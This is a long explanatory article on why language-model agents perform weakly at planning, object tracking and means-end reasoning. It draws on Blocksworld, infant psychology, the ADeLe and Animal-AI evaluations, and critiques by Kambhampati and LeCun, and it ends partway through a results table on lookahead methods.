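# How weak language-model agents are at planning, object permanence and instrumental reasoning, and why

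## What the three abilities are and how language-model agents work

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop in which it observes a situation, chooses an action, sees the result and continues until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and operate other programs.

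For work of this kind, an agent has to put its actions in an order that works, keep a correct record of things it cannot currently see, and notice when it needs something, such as a password or a key, only because something else depends on it. In many tests from 2023 and 2024, language models were much weaker at such tasks than at recalling facts or holding a conversation. Newer models do far better on some of these tasks. Researchers disagree about what the early failures meant, how much of the weakness remains, and whether the gains come from better models or from better software around them. Some of the disagreement is about words, since people use "planning" for anything from drafting a holiday itinerary to solving a puzzle in which one wrong move ruins the answer.

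### Planning

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that turns a given starting state into a state that meets a goal. A state describes the situation at one moment, usually as a list of the facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

This way of describing actions comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) gave every action an "add list" and a "delete list" and assumed that all other facts stayed the same. This saved a great deal of work, because an earlier system that treated planning as logical proof might have to prove after each movement of the robot that the boxes in the room had not moved.

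Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, write a planning problem as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where I is the initial state, G is the goal and the domain D contains the possible facts and the available actions. Suppose that s is the set of facts that hold now. An action a is legal if all its preconditions are in s, and carrying it out produces the new state

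s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. A plan is a sequence in which every action is legal when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal.

The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, where a single hand moves blocks between stacks on a table. A block is clear if no other block lies on it and the hand is not holding it. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) gives language models the rules in plain English. An empty hand can pick up a clear block from the table or unstack one from another block. A hand holding a block can put it down on the table or stack it on a clear block. The formal version in *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) specifies what each action changes. For example, unstacking C from A makes "holding C" and "A is clear" true, and makes "C is on A", "C is clear" and "the hand is empty" false.

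Suppose that C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

| Step | Action | Stacks on the table | In the hand | Clear blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; B alone | nothing | B, C |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A alone; B alone | C | A, B |
| 2 | put down C | A alone; B alone; C alone | nothing | A, B, C |
| 3 | pick up B | A alone; C alone | B | A, C |
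| 4 | stack B on C | A alone; B on C | nothing | A, B |
| 5 | pick up A | B on C | A | B |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B on C | nothing | A |

"Pick up A" is an illegal first move because C is on A, so A is not clear. A hasty solver might still start with it because the goal includes A on B. A plan-checking program would then reject the whole plan at step 0, even if the rest looked sensible.

Legal moves can also be mistakes. After step 2 the solver could put A on B, which achieves half of the goal, but then B could not go onto C until A came off again. The solver could also start with the other half and put B on C while C is still on A, but this buries A under two blocks. Gerald Sussman used this puzzle in the 1970s to show a flaw in programs that finished one part of a goal before considering the other. Avoiding these mistakes takes lookahead, which means judging an action by simulating what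 could follow from it.

The six-step plan is also optimal, meaning that no shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. Many tests of language models accept a valid plan of any length, which planning researchers call satisficing. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) do this in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of blocks, from 13 for three blocks to about 59 million for ten when the hand is empty.

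Filling in the last three columns of the table once the actions are given is a separate, easier task. It is an example of state tracking, which means correctly updating a description of a situation after each change. A solver that loses track of the state will eventually propose an illegal move, but even perfect tracking may not be enough to work out which move to make.

### Object permanence and object tracking

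Object permanence means treating an object as still existing when it is out of sight. The idea comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who hid toys from infants and watched whether they searched. Before about nine months, an infant who sees a cloth fall over an attractive toy does not lift the cloth, even though it can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that, for a young infant, a hidden toy no longer exists.

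Somewhat older infants do search, but often in the wrong place. As *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes it, nine-month-olds find a toy at one place, A, watch someone hide it at a second place, B, and then often look for it at A again. In Piaget's hardest version, the experimenter hides a toy in a container, takes the container behind a screen, leaves the toy there without the child seeing, and brings the container back empty. According to *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds’ Search Performance*, a successful search requires a mental representation of the toy, a record of its unseen movement, and an inference from the empty container to the toy's real position.

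A child could fail that task while being sure that the toy still exists. The child may lack object tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is which, and where each one is, as objects move or change. In a shell game, for example, a player can know that the ball is under one of the cups but lose track of which one. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) studied tracking in four-month-olds by moving objects behind two narrow screens, either continuously or with a gap in the path, and then timing how long the infants looked at displays of one object or two. The looking times suggested that infants use continuity of motion to judge whether they have seen one object or two. Experiments with one wide screen, which varied how long the object stayed hidden, found no evidence that infants use speed in the same way.

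By then, looking times had become the main alternative to search. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, showed 21 infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, until the infants grew bored. The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, staged with a one-way mirror, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had vanished, then swung back to reveal the box again.

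An infant who does not understand that the hidden box still exists should look longer at the 120-degree swing, because the shorter movement is new. An infant who expects the box to block the screen should look longer at the 180-degree swing, even though that movement is familiar. The infants looked longer at the 180-degree swing, the impossible event (p = 0.0004). In a control experiment, Baillargeon and colleagues put the box to one side of the screen's path, where it could not block the screen, and 22 other infants showed no overall preference. However, those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, so the control result is less clear than the main one.

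Psychologists have not settled the matter. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, varied which screen events the infants had grown used to, and concluded that preferences for novel and familiar sights explained the looking times. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) measured infants' pupils instead. It compared their responses to the same final scenes when they had reason to expect them and when they did not, and found signs that infants represented the hidden object at 18 months but not at 10.

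If Baillargeon and colleagues are right about five-month-olds, the infants' failure to lift the cloth needs another explanation. The researchers suggest that Piaget's task demands a second ability. The infant must lift the cloth only so that it can grasp the toy, and infants don't begin to combine actions in this way until around eight or nine months.

### Instrumental reasoning

The second ability is instrumental reasoning, or means-end reasoning, in which an agent works out that something it doesn't want for itself is a means to something it does want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls a person instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends", and it counts fulfilling a precondition as one kind of means.

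Suppose an agent is asked to fetch a book from a locked room, and the key is in a kitchen drawer. The agent was asked only for the book, but it can work out that it needs the key by reasoning backwards. To get the book it must be in the room, which requires opening the door, which requires unlocking it, which requires the key. So the agent goes to the kitchen first, even though this takes it away from the book. Nilsson and Fikes planned the same approach for their robot. Whenever an action would bring the goal nearer but was not yet legal, making it legal became a separate problem to solve.

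Planning and instrumental reasoning therefore overlap, because unstacking C in the blocks problem is a means to an end, just as fetching the key is. They differ in how much the problem tells the agent. A Blocksworld prompt lists every block and every permitted action, while the agent in the house may have to notice the drawer, guess that it holds a key and work out that the key opens the door.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses means that are superfluous because the end would come about anyway. Fetching the key would be superfluous if the door were already open. The encyclopedia also gives Ryan Millsap's example of a baker who needs a loaf and a cake. Baking a giant loaf would provide the loaf but use up the flour for the cake. As in Sussman's blocks problem, a good means to one part of the goal can interfere with the rest.

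AI safety writing often uses "instrumental" more narrowly, for the pursuit of resources or power as a means to other goals. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one of them, appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

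p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

In ordinary generation the model never changes a token it has already written, so if it writes "pick up A" too early, it can only correct the mistake in later text. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe most current AI systems as "essentially token-prediction machines", though they add that these systems show some capacity to generalise to new uses. One cannot tell from the procedure alone whether this kind of prediction can amount to planning. That may depend on whether training has given the network a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict what would follow from an event or an action. Researchers could read the world model in STRIPS directly, because it was a list of logical statements, but they have to infer a neural network's world model from its behaviour or from measurements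 of its internal activity.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. On the blocks problem, a model might write out the table above, row by row, before giving the six actions. Each row becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use a written record of the state. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In a typical form of this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, a program scores them, and the training adjusts the network to make text like that in the successful attempts more probable.

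A vision-language model takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. In the most common design, a separate network cuts an image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers in the same form the language model uses for tokens, so the model can process the image and words in one sequence. For video, the software usually passes on a sample of still frames. The language model therefore never receives details that the image network discards or events that happen between frames.

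To make a language model into an agent, a developer adds a harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, checks and division of work. Some authors call it a scaffold. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) built a simple harness that lets language models control a ball-shaped body and collect rewards in a simulated arena. On each turn, the harness sends the model a colour picture of the scene and the agent's current health and reward. The model replies in a small scripting language with three commands. "Go" moves the body a given number of units, "Turn" rotates it a given number of degrees, and "Think" does nothing in the arena but lets the model describe what it sees and plan its next actions. The harness translates the reply into low-level movements, runs them, takes a new picture and sends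 it to the model with the whole history of the episode.

The design of even this small program affects what the agent can do. The history serves as the agent's memory. Rotations come in steps of six degrees, and momentum carries the body a little further than the model's command specified. The model receives no pictures while a script is running, so it would not see an object roll behind a wall during a long "Go". Commercial agents have much larger harnesses, which may let the model run code and search files, summarise a history that has grown too long, have a second model check the work of the first, or split a job among several agents.

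### Performance and ability

A test measures performance, which is what a system did on particular items under particular conditions. Researchers usually want to know about an ability, which the system could use in any situation that calls for it. The infant studies show that performance and ability can differ greatly, because a five-month-old who ignores the cloth may still know that the toy is there.

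Language models can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Unclear instructions are one cause. A competent solver would produce illegal plans if the prompt didn't say that the hand holds one block at a time. A vision-language model may fail a hidden-object test because it never detected the object in the first place. Output limits can also cause failures. Corrêa and colleagues set Blocksworld tasks whose plans can exceed 1,000 steps, and on versions with disguised names, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. A model cut off shortly before completing a correct answer gets the same score as one that was nowhere near it.

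Success is just as hard to interpret. Voudouris, a researcher in Cambridge who applies methods from animal psychology to AI, retells a nineteenth-century report of a cat that opened a latched door by hanging from the handle, pressing the thumb-piece and pushing with her hind legs. She may have understood the latch, imitated people, or found the movements by trial and error. Testing her on a slightly different latch would help distinguish these explanations, because a cat that understands latches should be able to open it, while one that memorised a routine probably could not.

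Memorised routines are a serious possibility for language models, because their training text may include the test. Voudouris gives the example of a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several models correctly inferred that a character who reads only the label will expect chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, models still answered chocolate. They seem to have taken a shortcut from the label to the answer. But the wrong answer doesn't prove that they can't reason about beliefs, because a model that overlooked the word "transparent" might have reasoned well about the scene as it understood it.

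Planning tests have a similar problem. A solver can complete any ordinary Blocksworld task by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up, as the six-step plan above does. This method needs almost no lookahead and produces valid plans, though they are often longer than necessary. To make remembered material less useful, researchers obfuscate tasks by replacing meaningful names with random or misleading ones while keeping the structure the same. For example, "stack" might become a string of letters. Even so, Corrêa and colleagues found passages in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought where the model recognised Blocksworld and three other familiar domains from their structure alone.

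Comparing results from two versions of a task can sometimes separate these possibilities, which a single score cannot do. Baillargeon and colleagues made such a comparison when they moved the box out of the screen's path. If a model fails a puzzle shown as a picture but solves it from a written description, the trouble was probably in perception. If it cannot give the state after each action even when given the plan, it may be failing to find a plan because it cannot track the state.

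## What broad tests of ability show

Researchers and users often describe language models as strong in knowledge, language and social understanding but weak at planning, tracking objects and finding means to an end. This claim compares one model's abilities with each other, so testing it requires a common scale for how demanding each task is. A low score on a planning test isn't enough, because that test may be harder than the others. For example, a model could score 90% on an easy quiz and 40% on a hard puzzle even if it were equally good at both kinds of task.

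### How ADeLe builds a profile

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to supply one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method, ADeLe, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, starts by rating tasks rather than models, using 18 scales. For each scale, the researchers wrote a rubric that describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three sample questions per level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from existing tests. A logic puzzle that begins "if all A are B, some B are C" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the consensus of five people at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale.

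The researchers gave the questions to 15 models. The weakest, Babbage-002, answered 10% correctly, GPT-4o answered 71%, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 84%. To measure one of a model's abilities, they kept only the questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

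Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. This means it has an even chance of correctly answering a question at level 4.3, a better chance at level 3 and a worse one at level 5. Its performance, measured as average accuracy on these questions, was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40%, but the model's ability would stay at 4.3.

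In the simplest version of the method, the chance of meeting a demand d with an ability a is

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

A model with an ability of 4.3 has about a 79% chance of success on a question at level 3 and a 33% chance on one at level 5. A formula then averages the results for all the scales, giving extra weight to low values, because a model that falls far short on one demand will probably fail however strong it is elsewhere. Suppose that a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2. If the claimed pattern is right, a profile like this should show a model with high values for knowledge failing at a planning task because of one low value for planning.

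Zhou and colleagues also trained a statistical predictor on the ratings and measured how well it separated the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over the models, the predictor scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. Most of the drop from 0.81 to 0.75 came from the reasoning models. Predictions from a profile are therefore least reliable for reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks, and every planning benchmark is unfamiliar in this sense because ADeLe includes none.

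### What the profiles cover

ADeLe's tasks include university and law-school admission questions, chemistry, medical calculations, olympiad mathematics and questions about dates. All of them are text. They include no planning benchmark and no task in which an agent acts and sees the result. None of the 18 scales measures planning, object permanence or instrumental reasoning, although some measure closely related abilities.

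| Part of the claimed pattern | Scales that bear on it | What the 15 models showed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Five scales: natural, social, applied and formal sciences, and everyday knowledge | Very large models did well; small models did worse |
| Language | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression | The oldest models were very weak; few questions made high demands on expression |
| Social skill | Modelling other minds | Reasoning models did clearly better |
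| Planning | None; the nearest are logical and quantitative reasoning | Reasoning models did clearly better |
| Objects | None; the nearest is spatio-physical reasoning | Small models trained to imitate a larger one had trouble |
| Means to an end | None; the nearest is identifying relevant information | Reasoning models did clearly better |

The remaining scales cover attention, abstraction, critical thinking, awareness of one's own ignorance, and two sources of difficulty that are not abilities. These are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it.

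Knowledge is the best-supported strength. It depends mostly on a model's size, and the battery has thousands of questions that test it. The evidence for social skill is thinner, since only about 300 questions could measure it, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution. Social skill also improved with the same kind of training that improved logical reasoning, which makes it harder to treat one as a strength and the other as a separate weakness. A classic social question shows how the two can overlap. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the model has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may rate 4 for modelling minds, but a solver also has to remember where the marble was and what Sally saw.

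The spatio-physical reasoning scale is the closest to object tracking, but it is among the least reliable. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues report poor curve fits on this scale for several models, which they attribute to a shortage of easy questions. If a scale's ratings capture difficulty, success rates should fall as ratings rise. On questions where one scale was the dominant demand, this held for every scale except spatio-physical reasoning. An ability score on this scale is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has trouble tracking objects.

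ADeLe provides more evidence about reasoning in general. One 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored close to 100% on a set of primary-school mathematics problems, 61.8% on the easier half of an olympiad-style test and 13.3% on the harder half. ADeLe's ratings show that the reasoning demands rise from one test to the next, so a single score could make the model look either good at reasoning or incapable of it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) summarises the result as "AI can reason – but only to a point".

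Zhou and colleagues apply the same analysis to four puzzles that do involve planning: Blocksworld, the Towers of Hanoi, checker jumping and river crossing. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) had tested reasoning models on larger and larger versions of these puzzles and found that they did well up to a certain size and then collapsed. According to the ADeLe ratings, the demands on reasoning stay at middling levels, roughly 2 to 4, as the puzzles grow, and it is mainly the volume of work that increases. Even if every step is easy, a solver that gets each one right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that the models cannot reason, though many readers thought it did.

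This is a good reason not to read the collapse as a missing ability, but it isn't conclusive. An agent carrying out a 100-step plan still fails if it makes one mistake, whatever the cause. And since ADeLe has no scale for lookahead, a puzzle that requires more of it can only be rated as harder on some other scale. The volume ratings could therefore partly reflect the work of searching among possible moves.

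The ratings also suggest that a test's name is an unreliable guide to what it measures. A civil-service examination that its publishers present as a test of logical reasoning had considerable demands on almost every other scale as well. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one. A low score on a test labelled as planning could likewise result from the reading or knowledge it requires, or from its length.

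### Expert ratings and proposed frameworks

In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators, which also describe AI on several scales with levels. Experts assign the OECD levels, whereas ADeLe calculates its levels from a model's answers, according to the ADeLe Team's comparison of ADeLe with rival methods. The team have a stake in the comparison, but they grant that the OECD approach is simpler and useful to policy makers.

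Expert judgement can also cover abilities for which no good test exists. But the experts have presumably read the same studies of planning failures as everyone else, and if they rate planning low because of those studies, their rating adds no new evidence for the claimed pattern. The ratings may also lag behind the models, since experts have to revise them by hand.

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 divides cognition into ten faculties. It proposes what future tests should cover and doesn't report which faculties models are strong or weak in. The ADeLe Team's main objection is that the framework lacks general scales of difficulty. Without them, a model's score in each faculty would depend on which questions the testers chose, which is the same problem as with the quiz and the puzzle.

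Agreement between such lists of abilities is also weaker evidence than it looks. The ADeLe Team say that which list researchers start with matters less than whether they then check it by predicting how models will perform. If two lists both separate planning from social understanding, their designers found the distinction useful, but experiments are needed to show whether models actually perform differently on the two.

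### The Animal-AI experiment

Mecattaf and colleagues ran the broadest direct test of hidden objects and tools, in which language models steered a ball-shaped body around a simulated arena. The tasks come from a collection of 900, arranged in ten levels and modelled on experiments with animals. Voudouris and colleagues had earlier picked four tasks at random from each level and given those 40 tasks to 59 children aged 6 to 10. Mecattaf and colleagues gave the same 40 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each, so each model had 12 trials per level. They also had results from the ten best entries to a 2019 competition, which were programs that developers had trained by reinforcement learning in the same environment.

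The last column of the table states whether the middle half of the children, ranked by score, lay clearly above the language models.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Language models | Children clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach a reward in a large arena | Solved some tasks | Yes |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the more valuable reward | Solved some tasks | Yes |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get around walls, ramps and tunnels | Very low success | Yes |
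| 4. Avoidance | Reach a reward without touching harmful objects | Very low success | No |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Infer where an unseen reward must be, or push a block to knock one down | Occasional success | No |
| 6. Generalisation | Solve tasks like the earlier ones in new colours | Occasional success | Yes |
| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going while the lights are out | Close to zero | Yes |
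| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find rewards behind obstacles | Occasional success | Yes |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose between different numbers of rewards | Very low success | No |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use a tool to get a reward | Very low success | No |

No model did better than the competition programs on any level. On levels 3, 8, 9 and 10 the two groups were about equal, but both did so badly there that a real difference might not have shown up.

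The children's lead at level 8 fits the claim that language models have trouble with hidden objects. However, the models already failed most of the time at level 3, where they only had to get around an obstacle that partly hid the reward. An agent that can't reliably steer around a wall won't reliably fetch a reward from behind one, even if it knows the reward is there. To isolate object permanence, researchers would have to compare each hidden-object task with a version that requires the same route but leaves the reward in view.

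Level 10 is even weaker evidence because, although the models rarely succeeded, at least a quarter of the children did no better than the best-scoring model. The same is true of level 5, where some tasks require the agent to push a block into a pillar or ledge so that the reward falls off. These are the closest things in the experiment to tests of instrumental reasoning. The number of trials was also small. A model with a 20% chance of success on each trial would fail all 12 about 7% of the time, and the 12 trials were three attempts at each of four tasks, which is less informative than 12 different tasks would be.

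The controls also favoured the children, who could adjust their movement as they went. A model received no new observations while its script ran, so it could turn 180 degrees and swing past a reward at its side. Mecattaf and colleagues often saw a model line up almost correctly with a reward, miss it narrowly and need several more turns to come back. They may have contributed to this by instructing models in the prompt not to turn by less than 25 degrees. A model that was ten degrees off could then correct its aim only by turning too far and then part of the way back. Each model had at most 30 scripts per attempt. It also started every task afresh, whereas the children could learn from one arena to the next.

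The children had watched a two-minute video about the game beforehand. In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models something similar, a worked example with pictures, and repeated the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3 and reached the lower part of the children's range on level 3. Claude got slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2. Gemini got worse on levels 2 and 3. With so few trials, these changes may be noise, but they do not suggest that unfamiliarity with the game was the main obstacle.

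Mecattaf and colleagues concluded that the models may lack some of the physical common sense that children have. They acknowledge that on some tasks the steering may be harder than the reasoning. They tested models from around the middle of 2024, so the experiment is now mainly useful as a record of how well multimodal models performed then, and as a design that others can improve.

### One general ability or several

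Another kind of study casts doubt on the idea that models have separate strengths. Researchers collect many models' scores on many tests and use factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for the differences between the models. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, the method finds a single general factor. The NeuroCognition study found one across 156 models. If that is the right way to describe them, "good at language but bad at planning" might not be a very informative description of any particular model, because a model that is better at language will usually be better at planning too.

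Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. According to the ADeLe Team, Ilić found one in 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three that same year (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and Burnham, at the research institute Epoch AI, found two in 2025. The team attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the models and tests the studies used. Burnham's tests, for example, were mostly about reasoning and mathematics.

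They also point out that factor analysis can detect only abilities on which the models differ. If nearly every model in the sample is bad at planning, or nearly every model is good at it, planning explains none of the differences between them and no factor for it will appear. A general factor is therefore compatible with a weakness that all the models share, which is what people usually mean when they say that language models are bad at planning. It does count against the idea that some models gain knowledge at the expense of planning while others do the reverse.

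The training results in ADeLe are more informative on this point because they compare related models, not just unrelated ones. Knowledge rose mostly with model size, while logical reasoning, the use of relevant information and social understanding rose mostly with training to write a chain of thought. These measurements support the idea that at least two abilities can improve separately, but the division differs from the popular description because it groups social understanding with reasoning.

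Broad tests therefore support the three claimed weaknesses much less than they support the claimed strength in knowledge. In ADeLe, planning ability can only be inferred from neighbouring scales, which suggest that reasoning models should be considerably better at it than their predecessors. The Animal-AI experiment tested behaviour with hidden objects and tools directly, and the models did poorly, but difficulty with steering could explain much of that result. The newest models in either experiment date from early 2025 at the latest, and their developers have since replaced them. The ADeLe Team also says that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it built the first version of ADeLe.

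## The case that predicting text step by step is not planning

One explanation for language models' low scores on planning tests is that they produce text one token at a time. Several well-known researchers argue that such a system can write something that reads like a plan without working out what the actions would lead to. If they are right, more training of the same kind will make the plans more convincing but not reliable.

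### What the critics claim

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studied planning long before language models existed, argues with Valmeekam and other colleagues in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Planning, they say, requires knowing the available actions and assembling them into a sequence whose steps don't interfere with each other. Training text gives models plenty of knowledge about actions, and people mistake this for the ability to assemble a plan. The mistake is easy to make with a wedding plan, because nobody intends to execute it exactly as written. It is easier to spot in Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem in which one badly placed block can spoil every later step. Kambhampati and colleagues report that models guess workable plans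 more often when the rules are relaxed so that actions no longer interfere.

On this view, models do "approximate retrieval", reconstructing an answer from similar cases in their training text. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates to hear it had to reason, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. His group's main evidence is that models did much worse when the researchers disguised the names in a planning problem, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

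Kambhampati and colleagues also point out that a language model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question is. Suppose someone asks it whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic, and wants a yes or a no. A program that searches for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise may search forever. A system that always answers after the same short time cannot be doing that search. A model can, however, spend longer on harder questions by writing a chain of thought first. Kambhampati and colleagues answered in a footnote that this changes the nature of the prompt or the training. That was reasonable in early 2024, when users usually had to ask for a chain of thought, but it is less convincing for reasoning models, which write long ones without being asked.

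Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks language models lack a world model and doesn't expect further training to supply one. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports a talk in which he argued that a system needs a world model to plan, and said that almost no current agents "are capable of predicting the outcome" of their actions. He told Shwartz-Ziv and Roush (2025), in *The Information Bottleneck*, that the industry's path of more synthetic data and new twists on reinforcement learning is "just never going to work".

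LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him as saying that in these fields manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he made a similar point in Seoul in October 2026, saying that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, and that most information about the real world is much less so. Solving Blocksworld in text form is a matter of manipulating symbols, so a model that does it is a problem for Kambhampati's original position but not clearly for LeCun's.

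In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but expects LeCun's alternative to fail too. Marcus has argued since 2020 that a world model has to contain "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" about time, space, causality and objects. Such knowledge is closer to the lists of facts in STRIPS than to the internal activity of a neural network. He describes LeCun's world model as another network that nobody can interpret.

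### When the best-looking step is the wrong one

LeCun illustrates the problem with a user who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. According to *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, he says that many models recommend walking because the distance is short, without accounting for the need to bring the car. The drawback of walking appears only when one imagines arriving.

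*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea as a step-wise greedy policy. In each state s, the agent computes a score û(s, a) for every available action a and takes the action with the highest score. The score measures how good the action looks at the time and isn't guaranteed to reflect what happens later.

Suppose a traveller at a railway station wants to reach an island and has time for two journeys. One bus goes to a village that is on the shore opposite the island but has no boats. Another goes to a harbour much further along the coast, where there is a ferry. Reaching the island is worth 10 points, and nothing else is worth any points. The traveller scores each bus by how close it comes to the island.

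| First journey | Distance left to the island | Best second journey | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus to the village | 2 km | None that helps | 0 |
| Bus to the harbour | 20 km | Ferry to the island | 10 |

The greedy traveller takes the bus to the village and ends with nothing. A traveller who uses lookahead simulates one journey beyond each bus, calculates 0 + 0 for the village and 0 + 10 for the harbour, and goes to the harbour.

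Wang and colleagues prove three propositions, which can all be illustrated with small changes to this example. The first is that for any score that ranks one action above another, and any number M, there is an environment in which the greedy agent earns nothing and the best agent earns at least M. Even if the island were worth 10 million points, the traveller would still take the bus to the village, because the score depends only on distance.

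The second proposition is about beam search, which keeps several partial plans and drops those with the lowest total scores. A traveller who keeps two plans would keep both buses and discover the ferry. But if a third bus goes to another village without boats, 3 km from the island, the traveller will keep the two village plans and drop the harbour plan after the first step. However many plans the traveller keeps, they will drop the harbour plan if there are enough such villages.

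The third proposition says that in some environments every agent that relies only on these scores earns nothing, while an agent that simulates a single step further earns the maximum. An appendix shows that limited lookahead has its own blind spot. If an agent simulates k steps of a task that has H steps, and the rewards always come just after the point where it stops looking, it can lose at least

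R · ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With two steps of lookahead in a 13-step task, that is four full rewards.

These are worst-case results, because Wang and colleagues design the environment in each proof to defeat a particular kind of agent. Their appendix shows that an environment can also be designed to defeat an agent that looks ahead. The propositions establish that step-by-step scores can fail badly, but measuring how often they do requires experiments.

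### The experiments and FLARE

Wang and colleagues tested agents on knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts in which links such as "directed by" connect people, places and things. To find where the director of a certain film went to university, an agent could move from the film to the director and then to the university. Each move is an action, and a wrong one may leave the agent unable to reach the answer. The researchers gave the agent a portion of the graph that always contained a correct path, so a missing fact could not cause it to fail.

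They looked in particular at "myopic traps" at the first move. A trap is a move that ranks near the top by its immediate score but leads somewhere much worse than another available move, for instance because the answer can no longer be reached from there. The diagnosis used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The table averages the results over three sets of questions.

| Method | Started with a trap | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
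|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

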